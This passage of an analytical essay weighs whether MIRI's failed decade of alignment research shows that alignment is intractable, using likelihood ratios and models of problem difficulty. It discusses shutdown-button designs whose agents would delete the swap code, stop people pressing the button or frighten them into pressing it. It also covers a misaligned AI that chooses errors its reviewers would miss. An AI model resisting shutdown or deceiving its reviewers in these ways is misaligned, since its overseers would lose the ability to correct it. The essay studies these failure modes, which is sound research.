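A third list contains only solved problems. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers 61 conjectures proved since 1960, again collected with help from Wikipedia. It found no significant change over six decades in the time from conjecture to proof, although the number of scientific publications grew exponentially. In the 60 cases listed in its table, the median time was 33 years, and seven proofs came within ten years.

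With those seven, S(10) would be 53/60 and the likelihood ratio 1.13. The list leaves out every open problem, which should make mathematicians look faster than they are, yet the ratio is still small. It also leaves out conjectures that turned out to be false, which may have been resolved faster or slower than the true ones.

Much larger collections now exist, but they are less useful for this purpose. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) has 12,151 records of research problems, of which 3,389 include the year when someone posed the problem. The number of dated records rises from 260 for the 1970s to 869 for the 2010s, or about 3% a year. This supports Hisano and Sornette's claim that the supply of problems keeps growing, though recent problems may also be easier to collect. The compilers file most solved problems in a separate catalogue, and only 41 records have the status "solved". A survival function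 estimated from these records alone would therefore greatly underestimate how often mathematicians solve problems.

### How long theories took to mature

MIRI was trying to build a theory, and some foundational theories took centuries. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began the mathematical study of probability in 1654, in letters about gambling, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave it its modern axioms in 1933. Computability theory, which studies what a mechanical procedure can calculate, seems to have developed much faster. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each worked out exactly what a procedure is, then proved that none can do this.

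The contrast depends largely on the starting date chosen for each theory. Hilbert had already asked in 1900 for a procedure to decide whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, and answering that question also required a definition of "procedure". In the same lecture he asked for axioms for probability. The table lists an early and a late starting date for each of four theories, both defensible.

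| Theory | Early start | Late start | Maturity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1654, Pascal and Fermat's letters | 1900, Hilbert's request for axioms | 1933, Kolmogorov's axioms | 279 or 33 |
| Calculus | 1684, Leibniz's first paper | 1734, Berkeley's attack on its logic | 1821, Cauchy's textbook based on limits | 137 or 87 |
| Set theory | 1874, Cantor's first paper on infinite sets | 1901, Russell's paradox | 1908, Zermelo's axioms | 34 or 7 |
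| Computability | 1900, Hilbert's question about equations | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann's question | 1936, Church and Turing | 36 or 8 |

With the early start dates, none of the four theories matured within ten years. Taken at face value, this makes S(10) and the likelihood ratio both equal to 1, so a failed decade would be no evidence of intractability. With the late start dates, two of the four did, which gives a ratio of 2. Four hand-picked examples cannot support a serious estimate, but they show that the ratio can depend on which start dates are used.

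At the late starts, researchers already had a definite problem to work on. By 1901 Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction that any acceptable set theory had to avoid, and by 1928 logicians had an exact question. MIRI in 2013 had neither for alignment as a whole, though it had fairly definite puzzles in areas such as logical uncertainty. Its position seems closer to the early starts, so its failure to finish a theory within a decade is weak evidence of intractability. Someone who thinks the corrigibility problem was already well posed in the middle of that decade could reasonably use the late starts for that problem alone.

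The same argument applies to the length of MIRI's own effort. Counting from around 2003, when MIRI turned to alignment, to 2022 gives 19 years instead of about ten. This would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.11 to 1.21 under the exponential fit and from 1.78 to 2.2 under the Burr fit. But many of the extra years contained little research.

The end date is also a choice. Christiaan Huygens published a short textbook on games of chance in 1657, three years after Pascal and Fermat's letters, and insurers were using probability long before Kolmogorov was born. Engineers used calculus for generations before Augustin-Louis Cauchy repaired its foundations. If a usable but untidy theory would be enough to align an AI, the wait might be much shorter than 279 years. MIRI's leaders would probably reply that users of early probability and calculus could survive their mistakes and correct them.

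### What the records leave out

Conjectures usually become famous by going unsolved for a long time. If a graduate student settles one six months after it appears in a paper, few people outside the specialty hear of it, and it probably never reaches Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette warned that their list probably omitted many conjectures that lasted between a few years and a few decades. Bergal noted a similar bias towards especially hard problems.

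The number of missing problems could be very large. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown et al., 2026) gathered conjectures from mathematics papers, most of which appeared in under five months of 2026. After two rounds of filtering by language models, about 1,900 remained that the models judged open. By comparison, Hisano and Sornette had 144 conjectures from about four centuries. The Burr fit requires only that Wikipedia missed about 130 quickly solved conjectures over that whole period, so the fit's likelihood ratio of 1.78 is quite believable for conjectures in general.

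Whether the distribution is believable for alignment depends on which conjectures alignment resembles. A routine conjecture near the end of a paper is often a small step beyond what its author has just proved, and alignment is nothing like that. Famous unsolved problems are also an unfair comparison, because in 2013 nobody knew that alignment would resist a decade of work. Comparing it only with problems that resisted for decades assumes part of what the calculation is meant to determine. This makes failure look normal and so understates the evidence for intractability.

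A better sample would consist of problems that experts called important and difficult before anyone knew how long they would stay open. Hilbert's list of 23 problems from 1900 comes close. Max Dehn solved the third within about a year, while others stayed open for most of the century. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is an attempt to name in advance the most interesting unsolved problems among those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. However, it includes only problems that were still open, so the easier ones had already been solved.

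Histories of theories have a different gap. People write about probability and set theory because those theories succeeded, and much less about foundational projects that failed. A few failures are well known, such as Hilbert's plan to prove by elementary means that mathematics is free of contradictions. Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that the plan could not work in its original form.

Some of the missing failures may have been achievable, but only with more time than anyone was willing to give them. Including them would raise S(10) and weaken the evidence from a failed decade. Others, like Hilbert's plan, were impossible. They are a reason to start with a higher prior probability of intractability, but they do not belong in S(t), which covers only tractable problems. A reader who knows only the successes will therefore tend to start with too low a prior and then update too much on a failed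 decade.

Some records also make problems look harder than they are. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an online index of Erdős problems listed 685 of its 1,105 entries as open in October 2025. Solutions are scattered through the literature, so it can be hard to tell whether a problem is still open or was solved decades ago and forgotten by most mathematicians. If it was solved decades ago, the recorded waiting time is decades too long.

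Neglect has the same effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure, had fairly routine solutions, and had been forgotten until the index made them popular. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, similarly warns that most of its conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references. A conjecture can stay open for forty years because experts tried and failed to resolve it or because almost nobody worked on it, and we can't tell which from its dates alone.

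## Measuring the effort behind the failure

Calendar time is just as poor a measure of MIRI's work. Ten people working for ten years do 100 researcher-years of work, which a field of 5,000 people does in about a week. If the larger field worked for a decade without finding a solution, its failure would represent 500 times as much research as the small group's, although both could be described as "ten years of failure".

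Researcher-years are also an imperfect measure of effort. Five thousand people working for a week could not have replaced MIRI's decade, because some ideas only occur to people who have spent years thinking about earlier ones. But we still need to know roughly how much work went into the decade to judge how likely it was to succeed.

### The argument from little effort

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's two reasons against a large update were the small total effort and his doubt that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Both bear on one number. Let q be the chance that MIRI would have solved alignment in its decade, supposing that human researchers can solve it within fifty years. Then

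likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − q)

The report's first table gives ratios of 1.1, 2 and 10 for q values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When q is small, its exact value hardly matters, because lowering it from 0.1 to 0.02 only reduces the ratio from 1.1 to 1.02.

Someone who is unsure of q should average its possible values before calculating the ratio. If, in an invented example, q were equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average would be 0.5 and the ratio 2. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 5.6, which is wrong because it ignores that the failure is also evidence about MIRI's chances. If alignment is tractable, a failed decade makes it 90% likely that q was 0.1. Much of the failure's effect is therefore to lower one's opinion of the team rather than to raise one's estimate of the problem's difficulty.

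Christiano observed in the same post that researchers in other fields tend to pick problems that are just out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody had made sure that it was soluble. A group that would struggle with problems picked for being approachable presumably had an even smaller chance at alignment. That nobody checked whether alignment was soluble is also a reason to start with a higher prior probability of intractability. Christiano concluded that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, that it may well be very hard, and that humanity may fail even if it is easy.

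Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky moved too quickly from doubting that a problem has an easy solution to doubting that it has any. He believed that anyone writing off a line of research has to consider all the ways future researchers might carry it out, which far outnumber the versions that have already failed.

His example, the missing formula for corrigibility, is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. *AGI Ruin* mentions the failed search and uses the word "unworkable" in separate points, and the second has its own argument. Yudkowsky believed that corrigibility goes against the general habits of reasoning that make an agent capable. He compared training a system to be corrigible to getting one that has learned arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might achieve this on familiar problems, but he expected it to fail on new ones. Someone could find this argument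 convincing without knowing that MIRI had looked for a formula.

### MIRI's replies

One could reply to Christiano that few other people had worked on the central difficulty and that nobody else was better placed to solve it. Yudkowsky had already argued for both claims in *AGI Ruin*. He thought that the field of AI safety attracted people to problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that it had no way to recognise real progress. He predicted that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He also doubted that hiring stars from other fields at $5 million each would help, because they had proved themselves where good results are easy to tell from bad and probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties of alignment were. He did think that very talented people were a better bet than someone off the street, especially if they were still in their twenties, interested, and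 had done the reading.

Christiano accepted part of this, agreeing that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties and that relatively few researchers focus on them effectively. Neither claim makes the failed decade stronger evidence of intractability. The value of q depends on MIRI's chance of success, not its rank, and the best chess player in a village may still have little chance against a grandmaster. If other people's work doesn't count, the total effort on the real problem was even smaller than it seems, which makes the failure weaker evidence still.

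A different reply is that MIRI's staff learned more from the work than that it failed. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post defending MIRI's arguments, recalls a sentence from an early draft of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which said roughly that the technical intuitions gained from the corrigibility work were the real reason for MIRI's unusually strong confidence that the problem is hard. Christiano had suspected something close to this three years earlier. The post's writer thought the sentence belonged in the book, but also found it reasonable for outsiders to be wary of so much confidence. If the intuitions are sound, they are additional evidence that 1 / (1 − q) leaves out, because it reflects only the failure to find a solution.

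MIRI has not claimed that its search was thorough. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another part of the supplement, describes workshops on the problem with several kinds of mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. None came up with a really good idea. It adds that this doesn't mean the possibilities are exhausted, since people have not tried nearly as hard on corrigibility as on string theory, or been offered anything like the seven-figure salaries available for making AI more capable. MIRI and Christiano therefore seem to agree that the effort was small.

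### Counting researcher-years

MIRI says it spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2023, and projected $5.6 million for 2024. These totals cover the whole organisation, and they are a poor guide to research after 2020 because the budget fell much less than the research did.

Outside estimates put MIRI's research staff at about ten full-time people, or 100 researcher-years over a decade. The budget gives a rough upper limit. At an invented cost of $250,000 per researcher-year, including overheads, the $7.7 million MIRI spent in 2020 would have paid for about 31 researchers if all of it had gone to research. Ten years at that rate would be about 300 researcher-years. The true figure is probably between 100 and 300, and closer to 100 if MIRI spent less in the earlier years.

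To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose that a tractable version of alignment would take somewhere between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a log-uniform distribution, so that each factor of ten has a fifth of the probability. Both limits are illustrative. "Intractable" here means that human researchers could not solve alignment with a million researcher-years of work, which is 20,000 people working for fifty years. The probability that a tractable problem is still unsolved after E researcher-years is

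S(E) = 1 − log₁₀(E / 10) / 5

For E = 100, the logarithm is 1, S is 0.8 and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. For E = 150, the logarithm is 1.18, S is 0.76 and the ratio is 1.31.

| Researcher-years spent | Likelihood ratio | Belief in intractability, from 20% | Chance that raising the total a hundredfold brings a solution, if tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.16 | 23% | 46% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 24% | 50% |
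| 150 | 1.31 | 25% | 52% |
| 300 | 1.42 | 26% | 57% |
| 1,800 | 1.82 | 31% | 73% |

A threefold error in MIRI's staff numbers changes the final belief by only two percentage points. The lower limit on the effort the problem might require matters more. If the easiest version might have taken one researcher-year instead of ten, 100 failed researcher-years give a ratio of 1.5.

The last row includes other people's work. Technical AI safety organisations employed roughly 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Assuming steady growth, that is about 1,800 researcher-years over the four years, well over ten times MIRI's total for the decade. Anyone who counts all of it as work on aligning a superintelligence should update more than someone who counts only MIRI's. But most of these people study present AI systems and would not describe their work as a failed attempt at a theory of alignment.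 Yudkowsky has the least reason to include this work, because he thinks very little of it addresses the real problem.

Agent foundations remains a tiny field. In 2025, the organisations outside MIRI that worked mainly on it had about eight full-time people in total, though this leaves out academics and people working alone. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts AI safety research agendas by the problems they might help with. It lists six under the claim that corrigibility goes against an agent's nature, compared with 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values. These counts only roughly show where the effort goes, because an agenda can be one person or a large team and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

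The last column of the table is a reason to fund more theory. If the problem is tractable and 100 researcher-years have been spent, raising the total to 10,000 has a 50% chance of producing a solution. The 24% chance that the problem is intractable lowers this to 38%. The chance of a solution is higher in the lower rows of the table because the range has an upper limit, as with the desk drawers.

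However, eight people would take more than 1,200 years to do the remaining 9,900 of the 10,000 researcher-years. If all 600 technical safety staff switched to alignment theory, they would take 16 to 17 years, which might be too long for someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s.

Yudkowsky's doubts about other researchers matter a great deal to this forecast. If a typical newcomer contributes only 1% as much as a MIRI researcher did, then 9,900 researcher-years of new work equal 99 of the old kind, and effective effort rises from 100 to 199. Under that assumption, the chance of a solution if the problem is tractable is 7% rather than 50%. So two people can agree on a likelihood ratio of 1.25 for MIRI's failure and still disagree about whether to hire a thousand theorists.

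### Work that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can update only on the attempts they know about, and some parts of MIRI's work, including corrigibility, are much better documented than others. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* starts with an AI that has one goal until someone presses a button, and then has a second goal of shutting down cleanly. Each goal has its own utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The task is to describe an agent that leaves the button alone and installs it in any other AI it builds.

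A programmer might first try writing code that swaps the two functions when somebody presses the button. The agent then has a reason to delete the code or stop anyone from reaching the button, because the swap would be bad for the first goal.

The next idea is to combine the two goals into one function that uses the first goal's scores if nobody has pressed the button and the second goal's scores if somebody has. This agent keeps the code, but it also has an incentive to influence whether anyone presses the button. It has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button if shutting down would score higher than carrying on, and a reason to stop them if carrying on would score higher.

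One could then rescale the two functions so that the agent's expected score is the same either way. This works only until the first setback, after which carrying on is worth less than before and the agent again has an incentive to get the button pressed. MIRI found that at least one further proposal amounted to making the agent believe that nobody could ever press the button, which also creates bad incentives.

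Outsiders can follow each of these failures and judge how much of the design space they cover, but they can't do this for the 2017 programme because MIRI kept the technical details private.

Secrecy should therefore lead insiders and outsiders to different likelihood ratios. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the private work used either a promising approach, with a 40% chance of success if the problem is tractable, or a flawed one, with a 2% chance. An insider who knows the approach was promising should use a ratio of 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, while one who knows it was flawed should use 1.02. An outsider who thinks the promising approach is 25% likely has to take a weighted average of the two chances, which gives a q of 11.5% and a ratio of 1.13.

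Soares and Yudkowsky could be right to draw a stronger conclusion from their own work than anyone else can. But they cannot fully convey that update by saying they feel discouraged, because listeners have to allow that the two men may have misjudged their own approach. Christiano similarly complained that if twenty years of experience had supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should yield better predictions than other people's, or arguments that others could examine. He compared the situation to two mathematicians with conflicting hunches about a theorem. Both hunches may come from long experience with proofs, but settling the matter requires proving or refuting the theorem.

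Unpublished work also makes effort harder to count. If a group tries an idea, drops it and never tells anyone, others may unknowingly spend years on the same idea. Those years would add to the total researcher-years without testing anything new, so the total would overstate how much of the problem people had explored.

### When the researchers are AI systems

AI systems might still solve alignment even if human researchers cannot do so within fifty years. MIRI's failure is evidence about that possibility only to the extent that AI researchers would resemble human ones. If they work much as human researchers do, they add effort without changing the relation between effort and success, and a hundredfold rise in effort has about a 50% chance of success on the figures above. If they share the concepts and blind spots of the people whose writing they learned from, they may make much less progress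 with the same amount of work. If they think in very different ways, the human record is little evidence of what they could achieve.

Christiano expected AI to help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought AI systems would soon make small contributions by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he argued, it could probably also speed up alignment research greatly. He conceded to Yudkowsky that this doesn't remove the problem, because if humans fail to solve alignment, one has to ask why AI systems would succeed.

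As of September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had results for 68 open math problems in its FrontierMath Erdős collection. AI systems working on a fixed budget had solved two of them. These two solutions show that a long record of human failure does not rule out success by AI. They are weaker evidence that AI can solve problems that determined experts cannot, because it is hard to know how seriously anyone had tried.

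As in Christiano's argument about MIRI, failure on the other 66 problems is very weak evidence that AI can't solve them. Suppose that AI systems could solve all 68 given enough work, and that the fixed budget gave each problem the same chance of being solved, 2 in 68. Failure on any one problem then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − 2/68), or 1.03, in favour of that problem being out of reach for AI.

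AI labour may help alignment theory less than it helps mathematics, because much of alignment theory has no agreed test for proposed answers. A mathematician, or sometimes a computer program, can check a proposed proof, as with the 2026 proofs about the algebraic relative of P versus NP. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues studied also had tests for scoring their roughly 150 attempts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a thousand AI-written proposals for aligning a superintelligence is right, and that human reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would accept 90 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted proposal would have about an 8% chance of being right. Producing ten million proposals would leave that chance unchanged, because the numbers of right and wrong proposals accepted would grow in the same proportion. Better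 reviewing would raise it to about 99% if reviewers accepted only one in every 100,000 wrong proposals.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how good the reviewing could be. Christiano wrote that in practical research, checking an answer is much easier than finding one in virtually every domain, and he called Yudkowsky's contrary view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot work out all the consequences of what a more capable system proposes, and that the system might deliberately deceive them. Colleagues can hope to notice the errors a mistaken theorist usually makes, but a misaligned AI might choose errors they would miss. Reviewers would then wrongly accept a larger share of proposals when the proposals mattered most.

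The shutdown-button puzzle falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers can reject a design by finding just one situation in which the agent gains by pressing the button or by stopping others from pressing it, and AI systems could search for such situations far faster than a workshop of mathematicians. A design that survived the search would still solve only a simplified puzzle, and people would have to judge whether it describes anything they could build.

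## Allowing for attempts that share an assumption

Ten years of failed work on one idea can support a quite different conclusion from two years on each of five ideas, but a count of researcher-years treats them the same. If an idea could never have worked, people who keep pursuing it will keep failing, and the extra years of failure provide no evidence about whether the problem is intractable.

Inventors and start-ups face the same difficulty. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) modelled someone who keeps failing and can't tell whether their idea is bad or the problem is hard. Wu's example is a computer scientist who wants to build AGI but doesn't know which design would work or how large it would have to be.

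### A century on one idea

In Wu's model, the solver can think of a new approach at any time, for a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with probability v, independently of the others, and is otherwise flawed. The solver can't see which. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate k, which is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds. The probability that t years on one approach produce no solution is therefore

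S(t) = 1 − v + v × e^(−kt)

The 1 − v is the chance that the approach is flawed, and the rest is the chance that it is valid but hasn't succeeded yet. Write S_hard and S_easy for the two versions of this function. If the solver has spent t years on each of N approaches, Bayes' rule gives

P(hard | no success) = P(hard) × S_hard(t)^N / [P(hard) × S_hard(t)^N + P(easy) × S_easy(t)^N]

The likelihood ratio in favour of a hard problem is [S_hard(t) / S_easy(t)]^N.

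"Hard" means slow here, which is a weaker claim than "intractable". Suppose v is 0.25 and a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year on an easy problem and 0.03 on a hard one. These numbers are invented. A valid approach then takes 3.3 years on average if the problem is easy and 33 if it is hard. After ten years on a single approach,

S_easy(10) = 0.75 + 0.25 × e^(−3) = 0.762

S_hard(10) = 0.75 + 0.25 × e^(−0.3) = 0.935

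and the likelihood ratio is 0.935 / 0.762, or 1.23. The table follows a solver who began with even odds and never tried anything else.

| Years on one approach | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the problem is hard | Belief that the approach is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 53% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.23 | 55% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.18 | 54% | 8% |
| 50 | 1.07 | 52% | 4% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 50% | 1% |

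The belief that a problem is hard strengthens for about nine years and then returns to its starting level. In the early years, failure suggests the problem is hard, because a valid approach to an easy problem would probably have succeeded by then. After a century, a valid approach would almost certainly have solved even a hard problem, so the solver concludes that the approach was flawed. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so its failure is not evidence of difficulty. Wu shows that the same holds for any fixed set of approaches, as long as hard problems can be solved at all.

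Failure is also stronger evidence that the approach is flawed than that the problem is hard. Ten years without success multiply the odds of a flawed approach by about 2.5 and the odds of a hard problem by only 1.23.

If nobody can solve the hard version, belief no longer returns to the prior. S_hard is then always 1, and the ratio rises to 1.31 after ten years and levels off at 1.33. This version fits MIRI's decade better, because that work was certain to fail if alignment is intractable.

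### The most that one approach can show

The figure of 1.33 is a general limit. S_hard(t) is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. S_easy(t) is always greater than 1 − v, because e^(−kt) never quite reaches zero. Therefore

S_hard(t) / S_easy(t) < 1 / (1 − v)

Let v be the share of tractable cases in which MIRI's approach would have led to a solution. If v is 0.25, no amount of work on that approach can give a ratio above 1.33. For someone who gave the approach a 50% chance of being valid, the limit is 2, and at 90% it is 10. This is the earlier ceiling on belief in hardness, written in another notation.

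Independent approaches can together exceed this limit because their likelihood ratios multiply. With the same invented rates, ten years of failed work is stronger evidence of intractability when the solver divides the time among more ideas.

| Approaches | Years on each | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the problem is hard, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.23 | 55% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.43 | 59% |
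| 5 | 2 | 1.69 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.81 | 64% |

Dividing the ten years further would never raise the ratio above 1.96, and the periods would eventually be too short for researchers to understand a new idea.

Strong evidence requires many exhausted approaches. Eight give a ratio of at most (4/3)^8, or 9.99, so a ratio of 10 requires at least nine. Nine are enough only if nobody can solve a hard problem. If valid approaches to hard problems succeed at a rate of 0.03 a year, reaching 10 requires at least twelve approaches, with about six years spent on each.

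These figures assume that the ninth idea is as promising as the first. Wu notes that when approaches differ, the solver starts with the ones most likely to be valid. Later failures tell us less, because people expected less of those ideas. If nobody can solve the hard version, five exhausted approaches with a 25% chance each give a ratio of 4.2. If the chances run from 25% down to 5% in equal steps, the ratio is 2.3.

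The basic model also assumes that valid approaches are as common on hard problems as on easy ones, which seems doubtful for alignment. Wu's more general version allows hard problems to have fewer. Suppose 25% of approaches are valid if the problem is easy but only 5% if it is hard. After a very long failed effort on one approach, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.75, or 1.27, so belief that the problem is hard no longer returns to its prior. The limit of 1.33 still holds because it depends only on how common valid approaches are if the problem is easy.

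### Approaches that fail together

Multiplying the ratios is right only if the approaches are independent, meaning that learning one is flawed doesn't change how likely the others are to be flawed. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues rarely work that independently.

Suppose several approaches all rest on one assumption, which is true with probability a. If it is true, each approach is valid with probability w, independently of the rest. If it is false, they all fail. Once researchers have exhausted N such approaches, the likelihood ratio in favour of intractability is

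1 / [1 − a + a × (1 − w)^N]

This cannot exceed 1 / (1 − a), however large N becomes. The table sets both a and w to 0.5 so that each approach on its own still has a 25% chance of being valid.

| Exhausted approaches | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 17.8 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 315 | 2.00 |

Someone who starts with a 20% belief in intractability and treats ten such failures as independent would end at 82%, but the correct figure is 33%.

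*SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, gives an unusually clean example of failures that share an assumption. The researchers built nine networks of points and links, each with a hidden solution to the standard puzzle of finding the largest set of points with no two linked. They tried thirteen configurations of existing solvers, which used a variety of search methods. None of the 154 eight-hour runs found the best solution. The researchers had built the networks from a system of simple equations, and a program that recovered those equations solved each network in under 0.08 seconds.

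The failed runs also looked closer to success than they were. On the seven largest networks, the best solvers found sets that were less than 1.5% too small on average. But when Verma and colleagues translated the solvers' answers back into values for the equations, about half of the values they could recover were wrong, no better than guessing. However, the team designed these networks to defeat general-purpose search, so a quick method was available from the start, and nobody knows whether alignment has one.

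The commenter who replied to MIRI's 2024 announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original lines of attack, and said that many of them shared similar background assumptions. In the table, ten or twenty exhausted approaches are strong evidence if they are independent, but they give a ratio of at most 2 if they share an assumption that has an even chance of being false. Most of the real approaches were probably far from exhausted, so the true ratio would be even lower.

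The commenter's analogy was the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades searching for it. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, even after Einstein published it. The commenter argued that if a whole field works from the same mistaken concepts, progress can seem impossible when it is only hard.

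The ether is a good example of able people failing because they shared an assumption, but it doesn't show whether alignment is a similar case. The inventors of perpetual motion machines also shared a false assumption, that a machine could put out more energy than it took in, and correcting it didn't help them build one. The commenter also pointed to Newton, Darwin and Einstein as evidence that conceptual progress can come suddenly, after a period when outsiders see only someone doing something odd. But all three were picked with hindsight, and plenty of people doing odd things never produced a breakthrough.

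MIRI's failed shutdown-button designs all used utility functions. If those are the wrong way to describe an AI that accepts correction, the whole series counts as one failed approach. The mathematicians at MIRI's workshops probably added less independent evidence than you would expect from their number, because they seem to have worked on the puzzle as MIRI posed it.

As with Strevens's rule for dividing blame, the more someone trusted the shared assumption, the more these failures should change their beliefs. The commenter worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts and so was concluding that further efforts were doomed. Another commenter recalled arguing in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident about how hard alignment is. The two mistakes would go together, because people who trust an approach too much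 will also conclude too much when it fails.

### Turner's criticism and the rest of the field

TurnTrout is Alex Turner. The Future of Life Institute's *Alex Turner* page describes his research on "steering vectors", which change a language model's behaviour while it runs. He told the shocked reader that MIRI had started from incorrect assumptions. He also called MIRI "philosophically confused" and added that "of course they failed".

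Turner's claim that the assumptions were bad does not seem to rest only on the failure. He said he had written dozens of posts setting out his beliefs, criticisms and proposals. In one, he criticised the common practice of dividing alignment into an "outer" problem of specifying the right goal and an "inner" problem of getting the system to adopt it. He argued that this turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Someone who has read none of the posts should still move some way towards his view, because failure is evidence against the approach.

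Another reader in the same exchange went further than Turner, arguing that adequate AI agents already exist, so the problem must be soluble to a good enough standard, and presumably only a perfect solution is missing. Someone replied that present methods lack at least two crucial features, and that perfection was not the issue. Such methods would need to keep an AI's priorities on the intended goals once it could get around human control, and to work far outside training conditions, for example when AI runs much of logistics, research and security in novel ways.

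This answer doesn't refute Turner's criticism of MIRI, but it limits what follows from it. Even if MIRI's assumptions were wrong, everyone else could still lack a valid approach to the harder problem. In Wu's model, learning that one approach is flawed doesn't make a different, independent one any more likely to work.

MIRI's complaint that most other researchers avoid the core difficulties, or assume them away, creates a problem for its pessimism. If MIRI is right, most of the field's approaches would have failed whether or not the core problem was tractable, so their failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 however many people took part. The evidence about the core difficulties then comes only from the few who worked on them, mainly MIRI and people with a similar background.

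If MIRI is wrong about the field, many more attempts count, but researchers are still pursuing some of them, and one may turn out to be valid. The claims that everyone has failed and that hardly anyone has tried can't both be strong evidence that the core problem is intractable.

MIRI could reply that the avoidance is itself a bad sign, because researchers may be avoiding the core difficulties after failing to make progress on them. That is possible, but people also avoid problems that are unfashionable, badly paid or hard to publish on. The avoidance is much better evidence about timing than about intractability, since a field that isn't working on a problem is unlikely to solve it soon. That fits the pessimism in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which was about solving alignment "in time". In its 2024 update, MIRI predicted that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected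 direction, which is reasonable if the approaches tried so far share a flaw.

### Going back to abandoned approaches

A solver who knows how hard a problem is should work on each approach for a set time, then drop it for good. Wu found that when the difficulty is unknown, the solver should instead alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, and give every approach more time as the failures accumulate.

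In one of his examples, 75% of approaches are valid, and valid ones succeed at a rate of 2 on easy problems and 1 on hard ones. The best plan is to work on one approach until time 1.06, switch to another until 2.12, divide effort between the two until 2.25, and then start a third. Returning to the first approach makes sense because failure on the second makes it more likely that the problem is hard, in which case the first may have failed only because it needed longer.

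This effect can be small. In the earlier example with v = 0.25, ten failed years cut belief in the first approach to 11.6%. Ten more failed years on a second approach raise it again, but only to 12.5%. A fresh approach would then have about a 3.0% chance of succeeding in its first year, compared with 0.5% for another year on the old one. Returning to the old approach makes sense only if new ones are hard to find. They may well be in alignment theory, if only 10 to 20 people have ever come up with one. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update recalled that research ideas were the organization's tightest constraint.

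Wu's model also bears on when to give up. If hard problems can be solved, the solver never permanently stops looking for new approaches, even if they wouldn't have started had they known the problem was hard. As they keep working on the old approaches, they become convinced that those approaches were flawed, and they become more optimistic about the problem again. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops looking after some finite number of approaches. However, Wu assumes that the solver has nothing better to do. MIRI believed it had better things to do and was also working against a deadline, so the model doesn't show that it gave up too early.

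Incentives may have kept the number of approaches low. Wu also considered an entrepreneur who bears the cost of finding new approaches but gets only a fixed share of the reward, while an investor gets the rest. The entrepreneur tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. Alignment theorists are in a similar position, since nearly all the benefit of a solution would go to other people. This matters less for researchers who care about the outcome for everyone, as MIRI's staff say they do.

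Verma and colleagues describe what can happen when researchers give up on approaches too quickly. In their project, an AI worker agent running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote and tested programs, while an ideator running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the literature and suggested directions. A human researcher passed messages between them. Several times, the worker took a few small failed tests as a reason to abandon a whole family of approaches.

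This happened during the search for difficult networks. The worker had assumed that the solvers could handle any network below a certain size, and that one type of random equation system was the best available. The human disagreed and consulted the ideator, which suggested six alternatives, including one based on error-correcting codes. The worker tried that one, made early claims for it that failed on retesting, and moved on. Later the human asked which of the stored methods had the strongest evidence. The worker went back to the code-based method and developed it into the one that produced the nine networks.

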